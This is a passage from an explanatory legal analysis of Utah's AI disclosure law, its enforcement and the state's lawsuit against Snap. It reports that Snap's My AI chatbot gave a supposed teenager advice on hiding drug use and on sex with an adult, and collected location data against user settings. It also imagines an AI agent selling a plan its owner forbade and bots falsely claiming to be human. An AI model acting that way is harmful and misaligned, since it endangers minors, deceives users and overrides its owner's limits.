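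The case also doesn't bind a Utah court, and a different judge hearing a better-argued case might hesitate. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to the same group of scholars, described the ruling as a low-level decision that analyzed the problem "rather superficially". Utah's rule settles the question in advance for every statute that the Division enforces, so a company's lawyer can give the answer before the chatbot goes live, and the Division doesn't have to spend money litigating it.

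The two approaches also cover different claims. Moffatt won because Air Canada had been careless. The no-defense rule would not directly help a Utah customer who sued for negligent misrepresentation, because that claim comes from case law. Under the Consumer Sales Practices Act, the same customer would not need to prove carelessness.

The objection is mostly right about who would win. It is hard to think of a false statement by a chatbot since May 2025 for which a business would be liable only because of the rule. The rule is more likely to change the result when AI acts on its own. If an AI agent enrolled customers in a plan that its owner had told it not to sell, the owner could argue, without the rule, that the software had done something the owner never authorized. The part of the rule on violative acts makes that argument much harder.

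### The parallel rule in criminal law

SB 149 also added a section to Utah's criminal code. Under section 76-2-107, a person may be found guilty of an offense if they commit it with the aid of generative AI, or if they intentionally prompt or otherwise cause generative AI to commit it. The section before it has a similar provision on drones.

StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024) reported that people who use AI to commit crimes could be held responsible once the law took effect. They could already be held responsible for most such crimes, since a fraudster who writes emails with a chatbot is still committing fraud. The provision is more useful when the AI carries out the criminal act itself and the defendant only supplies a prompt.

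Since SB 42, the list of deceptive acts has not required proof of a state of mind, but the criminal section doesn't remove that requirement. Utah's general rule for crimes requires intent, knowledge or recklessness unless the offense specifies another mental state or clearly imposes strict liability. A store owner whose chatbot invents a refund policy without the owner's knowledge may therefore owe a fine under consumer law without having committed a crime.

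The section has kept its 2024 number, but it now uses Chapter 77's narrower definition of generative AI. It therefore probably doesn't cover someone who forges an ID with an image generator that can't hold a conversation, though ordinary forgery law still does.

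## How the Division of Consumer Protection enforces the rules

The penalties in Chapter 77 itself are civil, and the Division decides when to pursue them. The attorney general advises the Division and represents it in court.

### From complaint to penalty

A case may start with one customer's complaint, for example one that includes a screenshot of a chatbot claiming to be human. The Division then has to find out what the chatbot wrote to that customer and whether it wrote the same thing to others.

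For its lawsuit against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, the Utah Division of Consumer Protection gathered evidence by subpoenaing company records and setting up test accounts with reported ages of 13 and 15, according to its *Complaint and Jury Demand*. In a disclosure case, an investigator could similarly ask a shop's chatbot whether it is a person and save the reply, and subpoena the chat logs to find out how many customers asked the same question.

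Companies sometimes resist subpoenas. In July 2023, Utah went to court because TikTok was slow to hand over records, and the court forced TikTok to produce them, according to the Utah Attorney General's *Social Media Litigation*, a timeline of the state's cases.

If the evidence shows a breach, the Division has two routes. The first is administrative and allows its director to fine the business up to $2,500 for each violation. The Division has also long had general powers to hold hearings and issue cease-and-desist orders.

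The division can also sue. Under the act, a judge may declare that a practice breaks the law, forbid it by injunction and impose a fine, again of up to $2,500 per violation. The judge may also order disgorgement, which requires the business to give up money it received in violation of the chapter, and may direct that money to people the violation injured.

Disgorgement fits a disclosure case better when the violation brought in money. If a sales bot claims to be a human sleep expert and a customer buys a mattress on its advice, the Division can argue that the shop should give up the price, or at least the profit. But if a support bot dodges a question about whether it is human a year after the sale, the shop may have received nothing from the violation.

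If the Division wins a judgment or an injunction, the court must also order the business to pay the Division's reasonable attorney fees, court costs and investigative fees. For a business with five or six violations, these fees could easily exceed the fines, which is a good reason to settle early. Chapter 77 provides no matching award for a business that wins.

Anyone who violates an administrative or court order faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. The chapter lets the attorney general "impose" this penalty in a lawsuit, although judges normally impose penalties at an attorney general's request.

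Chapter 77 doesn't require the Division to warn a business first or give it time to fix the problem. The Utah Consumer Privacy Act, by contrast, requires 30 days' notice before the attorney general may bring an enforcement action.

### What 400 undisclosed chats could cost

The maximum fine depends on what counts as one violation, and Chapter 77 does not define the word.

Suppose a self-employed therapist uses a chatbot to ask existing clients about their symptoms between appointments. Over 20 days it holds 400 separate written chats with 250 clients, and neither the therapist nor the bot ever tells them that it is AI. This is a high-risk AI interaction in a regulated occupation, so the therapist owed the up-front disclosure. The director's maximum fine could be any of these:

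| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to run the bot without a notice | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each day without a notice | 20 | $50,000 |
| Each client who got no notice | 250 | $625,000 |
| Each chat without a notice | 400 | $1,000,000 |

The wording best supports counting violations by chat, because the therapist must give the notice before the start of "a written interaction". On that reading, a therapist who has 400 interactions and never gives the notice commits 400 violations. The duty concerns what clients learn, which weakens the argument that a single mistake in setting up the software is only one violation. Counting by client is more plausible if each client's messages form one continuing thread.

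An online shop with the same 400 undisclosed chats would face a much smaller maximum fine, because it only has to disclose when a customer clearly asks. If 12 customers asked and the bot avoided the question each time, only those 12 chats would be violations, and the maximum would be $30,000.

These amounts are maximums, and the director may fine far less. Chapter 77 lists no factors for choosing the amount, so the Division has a great deal of discretion, especially when a small practice has made the same mistake many times. If the therapist ignored an order to add a notice and held ten more chats, the penalty for violating the order could reach another $50,000, counted the same way.

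### Breaking two laws at once

Since 2025, a violation of Chapter 77 has also been a violation of section 13-11-4(1), the Consumer Sales Practices Act's general ban on deceptive acts by suppliers. The Division therefore doesn't have to prove separately that a missing disclosure misled anyone.

The link also lets the Division use the older law's remedies. In the Snap case, the state used that law to ask for restitution, actual damages, an injunction and civil penalties. Chapter 77's list of remedies doesn't mention damages, though it lets a court award "other reasonable and necessary relief". The chapter also doesn't settle whether the Division can collect a penalty under each law for the same chat. A business could fairly argue that it should pay only one penalty for one missing notice.

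### Whether a consumer can sue

Consumers may be able to sue over violations of Utah's AI rules because the rules are linked to the Consumer Sales Practices Act, which allows consumer lawsuits. Chapter 77 alone gives consumers no private right to sue, since its enforcement section gives powers only to the Division, the attorney general and the courts. Law firms commonly advise that the AI rules create no such right, but the link to the Consumer Sales Practices Act makes that advice doubtful.

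Section 13-11-19 has long let a consumer who suffers a loss from a violation recover the greater of actual damages or $2,000, plus court costs. A consumer can also ask a court to declare a practice unlawful or forbid it, even without a claim to damages. If a breach of Chapter 77 is a breach of the Act, a consumer should be able to use these remedies for a missing disclosure.

The strongest reason to doubt that consumers can sue is that the legislature left them out of a detailed enforcement section. But when it wanted to rule out private suits in the Utah Consumer Privacy Act, it did so expressly, stating that a violation gives no basis for one under that act "or any other law". Chapter 77 has no such sentence and preserves every other remedy under state law.

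Proving a loss would be the harder problem for most consumers. Someone who asks a shop's bot whether it is human, is falsely told yes and buys headphones that work has probably lost nothing. Someone who pays $40 to chat with a "live stylist" and gets a language model has a much better claim, and the $2,000 minimum would make it worth bringing. The minimum isn't available in a class action, so 400 such customers couldn't combine their claims into an $800,000 demand.

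The Consumer Sales Practices Act regulates suppliers, so it may not cover a therapist employed by a clinic, even though Chapter 77 puts the up-front disclosure duty on that therapist personally. The safe harbor protects a business with a clearly labeled bot from "an enforcement action", which may not include a consumer's own lawsuit. This probably matters little, because a customer who saw the label throughout the chat would struggle to show that a missing disclosure caused any loss.

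A court would have to accept this reading before consumers could rely on it. Still, a business that assumes only the Division can sue is taking a risk.

### Rules and testing agreements

The Division can change a business's legal risk by designating more uses as high-risk and specifying which disclosures qualify for the safe harbor. For example, it could decide how often a voice bot must repeat that it is AI during a ten-minute call.

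Whether the Division has used either power is unconfirmed, so a business should check the Division's administrative rules as well as the statute, particularly if it relies on the safe harbor.

A company can also negotiate its liability in advance through the AI office's testing program. Under SB 149, an agreement for this "regulatory mitigation" could set when the company must compensate users, how long it has to fix a problem before penalties apply, and how much the state will reduce its civil fines during the test. With a 30-day cure period, for instance, the therapist in the example might have avoided a fine by adding a notice within a month of learning about the problem.

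The protection depends on each agreement's terms, and the legislature revised the rules for these agreements in 2026. A promise of lower state fines also might not stop a customer from suing.

### The enforcement record

There is little public information about how the Division has enforced the AI rules, and it is unconfirmed whether any business has paid a fine under them. The attorney general's timeline lists lawsuits against TikTok, Meta and Snap, and none of its descriptions mentions AI disclosure. But the timeline covers only social media companies, so it would not show a fine or citation against a shop or clinic under section 13-2-12 or Chapter 77. A small administrative fine might also get no news coverage.

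The state's best-documented case about a chatbot is the one against Snap, and it doesn't use Chapter 77 at all.

### Utah v. Snap

Snap added a chatbot called My AI to Snapchat in 2023, using OpenAI's technology. By February 2024 Snap was answering a state subpoena. On 22 May 2025 the attorney general's office wrote to Snap that the company appeared to be sharing users' private communications with OpenAI and others, despite telling them it would not. The letter started the privacy law's 30-day notice period.

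Snap went to federal court before the state could sue. Snap (2025) argued that Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for other people's content, covered the features Utah objected to. That argument looks weaker for My AI because it composes its own replies. Snap also claimed that the threatened lawsuit would violate its First Amendment rights, and on 20 June it asked, without notice to the state, for an emergency order blocking the suit.

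Judge Jill Parrish denied Snap's request three days later. In the US District Court for the District of Utah's *Memorandum Decision and Order Denying Ex Parte Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), she called the emergency "entirely self-created" because Snap had waited until the end of the notice period to ask for the order. She also doubted that merely facing a civil lawsuit could cause irreparable harm, since Snap could raise its constitutional arguments in state court.

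On 30 June 2025 the Division and the state sued Snap in the Third District Court in Salt Lake County. The suit has three counts:

- **Unconscionable practices**, under the Consumer Sales Practices Act. The state alleges that Snap designed features, including My AI, to addict children, and released My AI without adequate testing or safeguards.
- **Deceptive practices**, under the same act. Snap allegedly misrepresented how safe Snapchat was, including by claiming that My AI took users' ages into account, and didn't adequately disclose what data My AI collected.
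- **Privacy violations**, under the Utah Consumer Privacy Act. The state alleges that Snap gave users no clear notice that it shared their My AI conversations with OpenAI, and no proper chance to opt out of the collection of sensitive data such as their location.

In tests described in a 2023 Fast Company article, My AI advised a supposed 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana, and told a supposed 13-year-old how to create the right atmosphere for sex with a 31-year-old. The Division's own investigation found that My AI kept chatting with users who said they were under 13, and that users could bypass its disclaimer by leaving the app and returning. The state also alleges that My AI collected location data when users had turned on "Ghost Mode", which hides their location from friends.

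The headline of the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025) focuses on the chatbot, although much of the case concerns older features such as disappearing messages. The state later made most of the redacted complaint public. According to News From The States, the newly public passages included internal messages in which senior engineering managers called the My AI rollout "reckless".

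Chapter 77 probably didn't fit these allegations. The state alleges that My AI was unsafe and collected too much data, not that it pretended to be human when users asked. The name "My AI" also makes a disclosure claim difficult. Chapter 77 took effect less than eight weeks before the lawsuit, after most of the alleged conduct.

If Snap argued that My AI, rather than the company, gave a child dangerous advice, the state could still invoke the no-defense rule without adding a count under Chapter 77, at least for conversations since May 2024.

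The case could also help settle whether Utah's disclosure duties apply to free chatbots. The state argues that Snapchat is not free, because Snap charges users by "taking their time and collecting and using their data", and that its services are therefore consumer transactions. If the court agrees, owners of free chatbots will find it much harder to argue that they don't have to answer users who ask whether the chatbot is human.

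Judge Parrish dismissed Snap's federal lawsuit, which Snap had filed before the state sued, on 24 March 2026. She did so to avoid interfering with the case in state court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). Federal courts usually leave such state cases alone unless the state is acting in bad faith or the circumstances are extraordinary, and she found neither, according to MLex's *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement* (2026). The dismissal didn't decide whether Snap had broken Utah law.

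The state case was still going after that ruling, and *Judge rejects Snap Inc.’s attempt to block Utah’s lawsuit*, in Brigham Young University's student newspaper, The Daily Universe, reported that the case was expected to continue. There is no public sign of a trial date or a decision on the merits. Utah's cases against other platforms suggest that a trial could be years away. MLex's *TikTok gets June 2027 trial date on Utah addictive design claims* (2026) concerns claims that Utah appears to have first filed in October 2023. At the same pace, the Snap case would go to trial in early 2029.

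A settlement could come sooner. Meta settled with Utah and 46 other states in August 2026, and KSL's *The next Big Tobacco?* put Utah's expected share at $212 million over ten years. That case was about the design of Facebook and Instagram, so the amount doesn't indicate what a disclosure violation might cost.

Other states are also using general consumer law against chatbots. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encourages users to harm themselves and others. Utah is not among the states listed in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

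### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that force AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. Utah's disclosure duties could face a First Amendment challenge, though a short, factual statement that a customer is talking to AI is easier to defend than most compelled speech. The order didn't repeal or suspend Chapter 77, because a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Congress could override the chapter, and the effect would depend on the wording. A federal law that displaced only AI-specific rules could remove the disclosure duties and the no-defense rule but leave the Consumer Sales Practices Act in place, so the Division could still pursue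 a business whose chatbot gave a customer false information about a refund.
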